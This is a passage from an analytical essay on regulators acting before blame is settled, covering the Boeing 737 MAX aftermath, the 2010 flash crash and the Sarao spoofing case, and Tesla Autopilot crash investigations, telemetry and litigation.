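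Another weakness of the December 2018 decision was that it relied on a fix by July 2019, and the repair took much longer. Had the aircraft stayed in service until November 2020, exposure would have been about 700 aircraft-years instead of 200, even without further deliveries. If 1 crew in 100 failed, expected crashes would have risen from 0.02 to more than 0.07. If half of crews failed, expected crashes would have reached nearly 4. The grounding may have made the review slower and more thorough, so a fix for aircraft still in service might have arrived earlier. But neither Boeing's six-week estimate nor the FAA's July estimate turned out to be a safe basis for accepting the risk temporarily.

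Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a spending bill that became law on 27 December 2020, 26 months after the Lion Air crash. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can take control of an aircraft without a command from the pilots, and how those systems can fail. According to a later Senate Commerce Committee report, it also extended federal whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers. It required the National Academies to review the FAA's risk method, a review that the family of a passenger who died in the Ethiopian crash had pushed for. The Act deals mainly with design, disclosure and oversight, and by the time it passed, the argument that pilots should have coped had lost most of its influence over the rules.

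The argument over blame continued. Ethiopian investigators published their final report at the end of 2022 and named MCAS alone as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service. Unusually, the American and French investigation agencies published separate comments. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that the crew had also used the electric trim inadequately and failed to manage the engines' thrust. It thought the airline had not prepared its pilots properly. The NTSB had already criticised Boeing's design and had no reason to protect it, so its comments are good evidence that pilots contributed to the second crash. The agencies' comments came two years after the FAA had approved the repair, which did not depend on how the argument was settled.

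In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request, over the objections of some victims' families. This was seven years after the first crash and five years after the MAX returned to service.

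## The 2010 flash crash: fixes before an agreed cause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the main American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Five weeks later regulators approved trading halts for individual shares whose prices moved too fast, although their staff could not yet explain the collapse. The staff published an explanation that September. Prosecutors named a suspect in 2015, and within a year three researchers argued that he had almost certainly not caused the crash.

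Within nine days of the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew which software had pushed the nose down, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying until another one crashed. After the 2010 flash crash, financial regulators knew much less, yet they restricted trading before anyone agreed on the cause. Acting in that order might be why a market manipulator stayed in business for almost five more years and why a planned set of rules for trading software never took effect.

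### How the market fell

The E-mini is a futures contract traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and its price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the index or to protect a portfolio of shares against a fall. In May 2010 one contract was worth about $55,000.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs reconstructed the day of the crash in a joint report, and MarketWatch published an edited version of its summary as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). All times are in New York time.

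1. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. the value of standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.
2. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. Its program sold at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale the same company had taken more than five hours to sell that many. This time it took 20 minutes.
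3. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batches. These firms seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so at 2:41 they started selling too.
4. Volume rose, and the program therefore sold faster. Soon the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with each other. If two firms pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, the volume is 10,000 and the program sells another 900, although nobody new has bought any.
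5. By 2:45:27 the price had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and less than 1 per cent of the morning's buy orders remained.
6. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied and then rose.

The fall spread to shares as firms that profit from price gaps between markets bought E-minis and sold the matching shares. Many dealers' systems then automatically stopped trading because prices had moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. Some sell orders found no buyers except "stub quotes", one-cent bids that dealers post because they must always quote a price. Some buy orders went through at $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, so investors who had lost 50 per cent got nothing back.

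### Rival explanations

The staff report presented the big sale as the trigger and thin, unsettled markets as the conditions that made it dangerous. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summed this up as "no one culprit". The staff did not name the seller, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that press reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company had said in May that perhaps 250 other investors were trading the contract on the day of the crash and that it had not meant to disrupt the market.

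CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected the day after the report came out. It pointed out that the seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, that more than half of them were sold while the price was rising, and that the seller made less than 5 per cent of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall (CME Group, 2010).

Those figures are compatible with the staff's, but volume is a poor measure when firms are trading the same contracts among themselves. Net trading by investors who were changing their holdings, not just trading in and out, is more useful. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts net and the buyers bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, sellers would have had about 45,000 contracts to sell, which the buyers could have absorbed. This assumes that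 everyone else would have behaved the same way, and some buyers probably came in only because the price was falling. Still, the program's sales look large enough to have pushed selling beyond what buyers would absorb.

CME Group also had something to lose from a finding that the trouble began in its market. According to Bloomberg, CME had concluded within four days of the crash that algorithmic trading on its exchanges was not responsible, and had suggested looking at the stock exchanges instead.

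The public mainly suspected high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before, and found that these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. That rules out panic or an attack on the market, but it does not make the firms harmless, because a firm that never holds much cannot absorb a very large sale. Andrei Kirilenko had been the CFTC's chief economist and helped write the staff report, so the paper is not fully independent support for it.

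### The trader in London

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) explains why spoofing can be profitable. Traders can see how many contracts are on order at each of the ten best buying and selling prices, but not who placed the orders. When far more contracts are for sale than people want to buy, many traders expect the price to fall, and some programs sell automatically.

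Sarao had programmers adapt ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the market and move them whenever the price moved. Other traders could see the orders but almost never got to accept them. Sarao could trade on the price movements that followed.

On the day of the crash, Sarao ran this program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), his orders reached 3,600 contracts and made up 20 to 29 per cent of visible sell orders. He altered them more than 19,000 times. BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015) reproduces the prosecutors' allegation that over the whole day he modified orders for more than 20 million contracts, more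 than the rest of the market combined, and made about $879,000.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a finance economist, a law professor and an astrophysicist, tested the accusation against Sarao in *The Flash Crash*. They examined all the orders visible at the ten best prices, millisecond by millisecond, as well as completed trades. Using 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they measured how far the E-mini's price moved in the five seconds after a change in the balance of orders. Adding 2,400 sell contracts at the distances Sarao favoured lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), whereas the price fell about 500 basis points in the crash. A second model, which let effects build up over two minutes, also produced tiny effects. The order book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

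"The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction" concludes that Sarao very probably did not cause the crash, and that even if he had, he could not have foreseen it. It agrees with the staff report that nervous markets and the large sale were enough to explain the crash.

Their result is an average, though, and an order's average effect in a normal market may not predict its effect when most buyers have left. They concede that nobody can rule out that some programs reacted to the lopsided order book and pushed other traders out. Terrence Hendershott, the economist who gave evidence for the CFTC, reached a different view from similar data. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, he concluded that the layered orders had contributed to the imbalance that regulators linked to the crash.

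The timing gives the government's case little support. According to the complaint, prices typically rebounded when Sarao switched his program off. But on 6 May he switched it off at 2:40, and the steepest fall began about a minute later. The CFTC could answer that he kept placing smaller spoof orders by hand until 2:45, and that the buyers he had frightened away did not return.

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and CFTC (2016) announced more than $38 million in sanctions. In the consent order he admitted that he had "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance". He agreed to this without a trial, so no court tested the evidence, and he agreed never to deny it in public. The order links the imbalance to the disappearance of buyers, and their disappearance to the crash. This resembles the link-by-link method that Australian air accident investigators use.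 Aldrich and colleagues instead asked how much the orders moved the price. Both findings could be right, so the settlement ended the case without establishing what caused the crash.

### Why regulators missed him

Kirilenko told Bloomberg that the agencies had based their study of futures primarily on completed trades. Sarao's technique depended on avoiding completed trades, and only 81 contracts from the layered orders he placed on 6 May changed hands. The study could hardly have found him, but it still reassured people. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quoted an analyst who concluded from the staff report that there had been "no market manipulation".

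The exchange, CME, had the missing records. Its executive chairman told a Senate committee in 2014 that it kept a complete record of every order. According to Bloomberg, CME had warned Sarao about his orders in 2009 and contacted him on the day of the crash. The case against Sarao began with a whistle-blower who had studied the crash, and the Justice Department hired an outside firm to go through Sarao's trades. CFTC (2015) alleged that by then he had used the program on more than 400 trading days.

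Introducing trading halts before finding the cause probably does not explain those five years, because the halts did not end the inquiry. Staff kept investigating for 16 weeks after the SEC approved the halts in June, and probably stopped because they had an explanation that fitted the data they had chosen. Sarao benefited because the regulators settled on a cause too early, a risk they would have run with or without the halts.

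### Fixes that did not need a cause

Under the first halts, trading in a share stopped across the United States for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent within the previous five. The SEC approved them as a trial, for the S&P 500 companies on 10 June 2010 and for about a thousand companies and some funds on 10 September.

In their preliminary study of 18 May, regulators found no sign of a typing error, hacking or terrorism but could not rule them out, according to CU Times' *No Fat Finger in Market Drop* (2010). They were weighing six possible explanations and already planning stronger trading halts. When their advisory committee met on 24 May, staff still had not identified the exact causes, according to *Special Report* (2010) from FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

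| Response | Timing | Did it depend on knowing the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute halts in single shares | SEC approval in June 2010 | No, a fast price move is enough |
| Credit and size checks on orders before they reach an exchange | SEC adoption in November 2010 | No, the SEC had proposed them in January 2010 |
| Ban on stub quotes | In force from December 2010 | Only on one that nobody disputed |
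| Limits that block trades too far from recent prices | In force from April 2013 | No |
| Consolidated audit trail, a database of orders | SEC proposal in May 2010, broker reporting from June 2020 | No, its purpose was to help find causes |
| Regulation AT, rules for trading software | CFTC proposal in November 2015, withdrawal in June 2020 | Partly, it assumed that poorly controlled software was a danger |

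A trading halt does little harm and is easy to reverse, so by the expected-value rule for interim measures it was worth trying even if each theory of the crash was unlikely. Adopting one also didn't require blaming anyone, which may be why the dispute delayed it so little. CME Group rejected the staff's account of the crash and, in the same statement, asked for uniform price limits, brief pauses in trading and an end to stub quotes. The exchange earned fees on large automated sales and would probably have been less receptive to a rule that treated them as the problem.

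Regulators did need some reason to think halts would work, and their best evidence was the five-second pause in Chicago. That evidence is open to dispute, because Aldrich and colleagues found that prices kept drifting down for about 15 seconds after trading resumed, and that the usual link between futures in Chicago and shares on Nasdaq did not return until about 2:55.

Aldrich and colleagues suggested another possible reason for the recovery. Nearly a fifth of the day's trading in the largest S&P 500 fund took place off the exchanges, and from 2:42:45 some of those trades reached the public price feed late, without a warning label. Programs may have seen two prices for the same thing and stopped trading. The labels appeared at 2:46:18, once the delay had reached the legal reporting limit of 90 seconds. Prices in the feed differed by more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second 878 times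 that day, while none of the other 33 days in their sample had more than one such gap. They call the idea preliminary, since the late reports may just have been a symptom of frantic trading. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, had already cut the reporting limit to 30 seconds in November 2010, more than five years before they published.

They also built a simulation that helps explain why a pause might work. Two simulated high-frequency traders chased any price that moved twice in the same direction, while a third participant represented all other traders. When the other traders took 70 per cent of the turns, 11 of 100 simulated markets crashed, or 22 with extra selling like that of 6 May. When they took 50 per cent, 53 crashed, or 68 with the extra selling. The other traders' absence therefore caused more crashes than the big sale did, and a pause gives them time to come back. The percentages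 are weak evidence about real markets, because the high-frequency traders crash the simulated market partly because they are programmed to chase prices.

Halts have since had mixed results. On 24 August 2015 the newer price limits set off well over a thousand of them, mostly in exchange-traded funds. The halts gave dealers who could not tell what a fund was worth another reason not to trade. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide halts took effect on four days. Regulators had made these halts more sensitive after 2010, but had not designed them with a pandemic in mind.

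### The missing data

The SEC proposed the consolidated audit trail 20 days after the crash so that regulators could follow every order in American shares and options from start to finish, including cancelled ones. In *The Telltale Trade*, a trade-press column on the staff report, Daly thought regulators could do little more to prevent another crash beyond the halts and this database.

Brokers did not begin reporting to the consolidated audit trail until June 2020, ten years after the crash. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in July 2012 but left the exchanges and FINRA to design the system, and did not approve their plan until November 2016. The exchanges missed their first reporting deadline a year later and replaced their contractor in 2019. The arguments continued after the system was running. In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting customers' names, addresses and years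 of birth, and that July a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for sharing the cost.

These disputes were about money, privacy and who should build the database. The disagreement over what caused the flash crash had little to do with them and, if anything, strengthened the case for building it.

The audit trail would not have caught Sarao, however, because it covers shares and options, and the E-mini is a futures contract regulated by the CFTC. Its director of market oversight told senators in May 2014 that the agency needed more detailed trade data. Order records for futures stayed mainly with the exchanges, including the one that had been writing to Sarao since 2009.

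### Rules for the software

The CFTC proposed Regulation AT (for "automated trading") in November 2015. It would have made firms test their trading programs, limit the size and number of orders, and in some cases register with the agency. The most contentious clause would have required them to keep their source code available for the CFTC or the Justice Department to inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms, which regard that code as their most valuable secret, objected strongly.

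Little evidence suggests that the dispute over the flash crash stopped the rule. The CFTC developed the proposal from a 2013 consultation and published it seven months after charging Sarao, when the official account of the crash was most in doubt. The dispute may have weakened the case for the rule, because supporters could not show that it would have prevented the crash. The big seller's program followed its user's instructions, so it would have passed a test for malfunctions, though a limit on its selling rate might have helped. Sarao's code would have been incriminating, but an inspector would first have needed a reason to request it from a trader who had never registered with the CFTC.

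The fight over source code did more harm, delaying the proposal by a year. In November 2016 the CFTC offered a version that let staff see the code only with the commissioners' approval or a subpoena, but this did not satisfy the industry. The clause cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the agency could have dropped it and kept the testing and the order limits.

The change of government best explains the outcome. The revised version of Regulation AT came out days before the 2016 presidential election. J. Christopher Giancarlo, the Republican commissioner who had opposed the source-code clause, became acting chairman in January 2017, and the proposal went no further. The audit trail also met plenty of opposition, but its opponents had to undo a decision rather than simply wait, because the SEC had adopted its rule in 2012 and approved the plan a week after the election.

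Earlier action might therefore have saved the rule, but the CFTC took five and a half years to propose it. Its leaders complained of chronic underfunding, and after the 2008 financial crisis Congress had given the agency many other rules to write. Either is a more likely reason for the delay than uncertainty over what happened on 6 May.

In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT, and that December it instead adopted a short set of principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing and detecting disruption by automated traders. One of those exchanges, CME, had warned Sarao in 2009 and still had him as a customer in April 2015.

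## Driver-assistance crashes and who holds the evidence

The Chicago exchange had a record of every order Navinder Sarao placed, and regulators wrote their account of the flash crash without using most of it. Carmakers now hold similar records of road crashes. Driver-assistance software steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it at all times. A car with this software logs its speed, pedal positions, what its cameras detected and whether the software was on. This telemetry can often show whether the driver or the software was controlling the car, and the carmaker may receive it within minutes of a crash.

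Tesla has the most at stake of any American company. Its Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front, and its Full Self-Driving software also follows a route through city streets. Drivers must watch the road while using either system. After a crash, Tesla usually blames the driver, and it is often the only party with the data to show whether that is right.

### Seven and a half years to a recall

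In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a Florida highway. Neither the car nor its driver, who died, braked. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. The agency also wrote in its closing report that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40 per cent after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers.

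The NTSB investigated the same crash and, according to Fortune (2018), concluded that Tesla's technology had contributed because drivers could too easily let the car steer itself. In September 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their systems to the roads they were designed for and better detect whether drivers were paying attention. The other five replied. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit another lorry crossing a Florida road, killing the car's driver. Tesla had still not replied to the recommendations by February 2020, and the NTSB has no power to enforce them.

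NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had run into parked emergency vehicles, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed the case that April. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

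- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched Autosteer off without meaning to.

At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong use that the maker could have expected.

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for all of the roughly two million cars with Autopilot. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but acknowledged in the filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Its software update strengthened the warnings to drivers but did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads, although the NTSB had recommended that restriction in 2017. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked.

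The recall came 91 months after the first death, and NHTSA imposed no interim restriction in the meantime.

| Period | Length | What NHTSA was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 to January 2017 | 8 months | First investigation, closed with no defect found |
| January 2017 to August 2021 | 55 months | Studying individual crashes, with no defect investigation of Autopilot open |
| August 2021 to December 2023 | 28 months | Second investigation, leading to the recall |

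The argument over blame did not noticeably slow NHTSA once it was looking for a defect again. Its preliminary evaluation took ten months, about half the average in the Inspector General's sample from 2018 and 2019. Most of the delay came from the 55 months between its two investigations. NHTSA had the same legal powers in 2017 as in 2021, so a lack of power does not explain why it stopped looking. Its acceptance that drivers were responsible probably explains part of the gap, because the weakness it eventually acted on was the one the NTSB had described in 2017. But by 2021 there were also many more Teslas on the road, many more crashes to study and a new administration in Washington.

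### Miles that went missing

Tesla could cite the 40 per cent figure as an official answer to its critics, and did so in March 2018 after a driver using Autopilot died in Mountain View, California. That May, NHTSA said it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was. In February 2019, Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm that had sued for the underlying data, explained what was wrong with the figure.

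NHTSA had used Tesla's records to compare airbag deployments per mile before and after the company installed Autosteer, whether or not drivers were using it. For most of the roughly 44,000 cars, some of the mileage from before the installation was missing, and the calculation in effect counted the missing miles as zero. If a fleet had 100 crashes in 100 million miles before installation, but 40 million of those miles were missing, its earlier rate would appear to be 100 crashes in 60 million miles, or 1.67 per million. An unchanged rate of 1 per million after installation would then look like a 40 per cent fall.

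Only 5,714 cars had complete records, and their crash rate rose by 59 per cent after Autosteer was installed. That group was too small and unusual to show that Autosteer caused crashes, but the official figure was not evidence that it prevented them. For two years, people who cited the figure were relying on data that only Tesla and NHTSA could check.

### Fewer crashes overall, more on every road

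Complete mileage data would not have settled the question either, because drivers choose where to use driver assistance. Suppose unaided drivers and assisted cars each cover 100 million miles. Unaided drivers cover 30 per cent of their miles on motorways, where they crash once every 4 million miles, and the rest in cities, where they crash once every million. Assisted cars cover 90 per cent of their miles on motorways, where they crash once every 3 million miles, and the rest in cities, where they crash once every 0.9 million. Assisted cars would have about 41 crashes and unaided drivers about 78, even though assisted cars crash more often per mile on both kinds of road.

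| Road | Unaided miles | Unaided crashes | Assisted miles | Assisted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 million | 7.5 | 90 million | 30 |
| City | 70 million | 70 | 10 million | 11.1 |
| Total | 100 million | 77.5 | 100 million | 41.1 |

The assisted cars have 47 per cent fewer crashes in total. Yet per mile they crash 33 per cent more often on motorways and 11 per cent more often in cities. They look safer only because they spend most of their time on the safer kind of road. A fairer comparison asks how many crashes unaided drivers would have had over the same routes as the assisted cars:

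90 ÷ 4 + 10 ÷ 1 = 32.5

The assisted cars had 41.1, which is 26 per cent more.

These numbers are invented, and real ones might favour the software. Finding out requires the mileage on each kind of road with the software on and off, and Tesla holds that data. For years the company's public safety reports compared Autopilot driving, which was mostly on motorways, with an average for all American driving. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and drivers may switch the software off when conditions get difficult, in which case the hardest miles count as unaided.

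The 2023 recall rested on how the crashes happened, so NHTSA could act without settling whether Autopilot made driving safer overall.

### Misuse that a maker can expect

Tesla tells drivers to watch the road, and many drivers in NHTSA's crash files were not doing so. American law can still treat the car as defective. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered truck wheels that General Motors said had broken because owners overloaded the trucks. The court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, which could include those caused by abuse the maker could reasonably foresee.

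State courts apply a similar idea when injured people sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues for Tesla, describes two tests that Florida's courts use. The first is whether the product was as safe as ordinary buyers would expect in any "reasonably foreseeable" use, including misuse. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether the product was unsafe without it. A user's carelessness therefore does not clear the maker, and a jury can find both at fault and divide the damages. Florida also protects makers from hindsight by judging a design against the technical knowledge of the time.

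In the pump example, the nurse misused the alarm by silencing it, but complaints from two hospitals would have made that misuse foreseeable. Telemetry can give a carmaker much better warning than complaints, because it can record each driver's misuse as it happens.

### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

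In three months of owning the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", which Autopilot gives to inattentive drivers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. On his last drive he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have given him another. Tesla had recorded this behaviour without significantly restricting his use of the system. The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane country road.

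Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of data on what its systems had detected and done. Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and their lawyers began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers, did not find the snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent it. In October 2024 the plaintiffs' experts recovered a copy from the car's own computer, along with proof that Tesla had received the original. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had found the copy within minutes, in a Starbucks near Miami airport.

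The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the evidence. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had done either deliberately. She found the company negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

Both sides used the snapshot at the trial. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour a car travels 91 feet a second, so a warning at the first detection would have given McGee less than two seconds. He admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds away at that speed. Tesla's lawyer told jurors that this made the data "amazingly helpful". But a car braking hard on a dry road needs roughly 160 feet to stop from that speed, so automatic braking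 at 170 feet might have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. The car neither braked nor sounded an alarm for the obstacles.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Its share of the compensation was about $43 million, and jurors added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had won two earlier trials over its driver assistance and settled at least four other cases.

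Tesla's failure to produce the snapshot set the plaintiffs back well over a year, but it did not delay the recall, which came ten months before they recovered the data. NHTSA can demand records from a carmaker without suing. Private claimants may find this kind of evidence even harder to get in future. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened its controls and he could no longer extract the data from a similar crash. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes a lawyer who advises owners to stop their insurer from disposing of a wrecked car until somebody has established what happened.

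### Tesla's defence

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark, had his foot on the accelerator and was looking for his phone. The plaintiffs' experts said the car should have restricted where Autopilot worked, watched the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla replied that no car in the world had all of these features in 2019. This is a good defense for lacking the third feature, but General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with the first two since 2017. Its hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera.

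The defense's causal argument is stronger. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that drivers of ordinary cars run the same stop sign. The plaintiffs replied that McGee had become complacent because he misunderstood what the system could do. He testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, although he also knew he was responsible for driving safely.

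Tesla also complained that jurors heard about its handling of the data after the judge had found no bad faith. The complaint has some merit, since a clumsy search does little to show whether a car is defective. Thadani and Siddiqui quoted someone familiar with the company's thinking who believed the issue probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". If so, Tesla would have been better off finding the data early, especially since it considered them helpful.

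Tesla's broadest claim is that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from offering such features. The Chamber of Commerce adds that a car designed to brake for objects beside the road would sometimes brake unnecessarily and might be hit from behind. These risks are real, but whether Autopilot protects more people than it endangers depends on the same mileage figures that the invented example needed, so Tesla is best placed to prove its claim.

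Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal, and Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Tesla relies partly on a Florida appeals court's ruling that barred punitive damages in the lawsuit over the March 2019 lorry crash.

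### What the public can see

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered carmakers to report serious crashes in which driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. Before that, the agency had relied heavily on complaints, press reports and information carmakers volunteered. Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if its only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing.

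Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 crash reports, about 85 per cent of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Fred Lambert edits Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, and often criticises Tesla, but he acknowledges that its drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's. He objects that Tesla claims business confidentiality for the description of what happened in 99.9 per cent of its reports, and also withholds the software version and whether the system was meant for that road. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions.

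Electrek's staff match the unredacted details, such as the city, month and speed, to local news stories about fatal accidents. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further matches in November. NHTSA sees the full reports, so the redactions do not directly delay its investigations. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking its conclusions, and an outside firm discovered the missing miles behind the 40 per cent figure.

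NHTSA's information is also incomplete, as its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility shows. The agency opened the case in October 2024 after four reported crashes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The number of cars covered rose from 2.4 million to NHTSA's estimate of 3,203,754.

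NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes Tesla software that failed to detect when glare or something in the air was obscuring its cameras, or warned the driver only just before the impact. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

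Seventeen months into the investigation, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported as a result. This is better evidence than the Key Largo case that a manufacturer's control of the data can hinder a regulator. It is less clear whether this slowed the investigation, because the preliminary evaluation took 517 days, less than the average of 617 in the Inspector General's 2018–19 sample.

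### When the data clear the maker

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles an hour and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Condon (2026) reported in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* that the driver told police he had been using the self-driving software. Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that local authorities also said at first that driver assistance was on.

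The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI wrote on social media that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. Two weeks later, the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed Tesla's account. It gave the accelerator position as 100 per cent and the speed limit as 30 miles an hour. Telemetry resolved in 26 days a question that Toyota's drivers and engineers argued over for years.

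The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The pedal reading makes a steering or braking error by Full Self-Driving a poor explanation for the crash, but it cannot show whether the driver was conscious. He said he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The reading also does not settle whether a car should obey a fully pressed accelerator when its cameras show a house ahead.

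Something similar happened after a fatal crash near Spring, Texas, in April 2021. Police said nobody had been in the driver's seat, and many people assumed Autopilot had been driving. The NTSB tested a similar car at the site and found that Autosteer would not switch on there (NTSB, 2021). It later concluded that a drunk driver had been speeding. In both Texas cases, the first public explanation pointed to the machine, the reverse of what the moral crumple zone would predict.

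However, Tesla can choose which data to publish. It described the driver's pedal use within days of the Katy crash. But after a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man, Lambert reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) that the company's federal filing recorded driver assistance as on but withheld the details. The software may have caused that crash, or the driver may have overridden it, as in Katy. If Tesla had withheld the same details about Katy, its report would also show only that driver assistance was on.

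## Automated benefit debts: when the state runs the system

The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran an automated Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, popularly known as Robodebt. DHS also held the records of how it worked and decided whether to change it. Tesla decides which of its crash data the public sees, but NHTSA can demand the rest and press for a recall, and no regulator had that kind of power over Robodebt.

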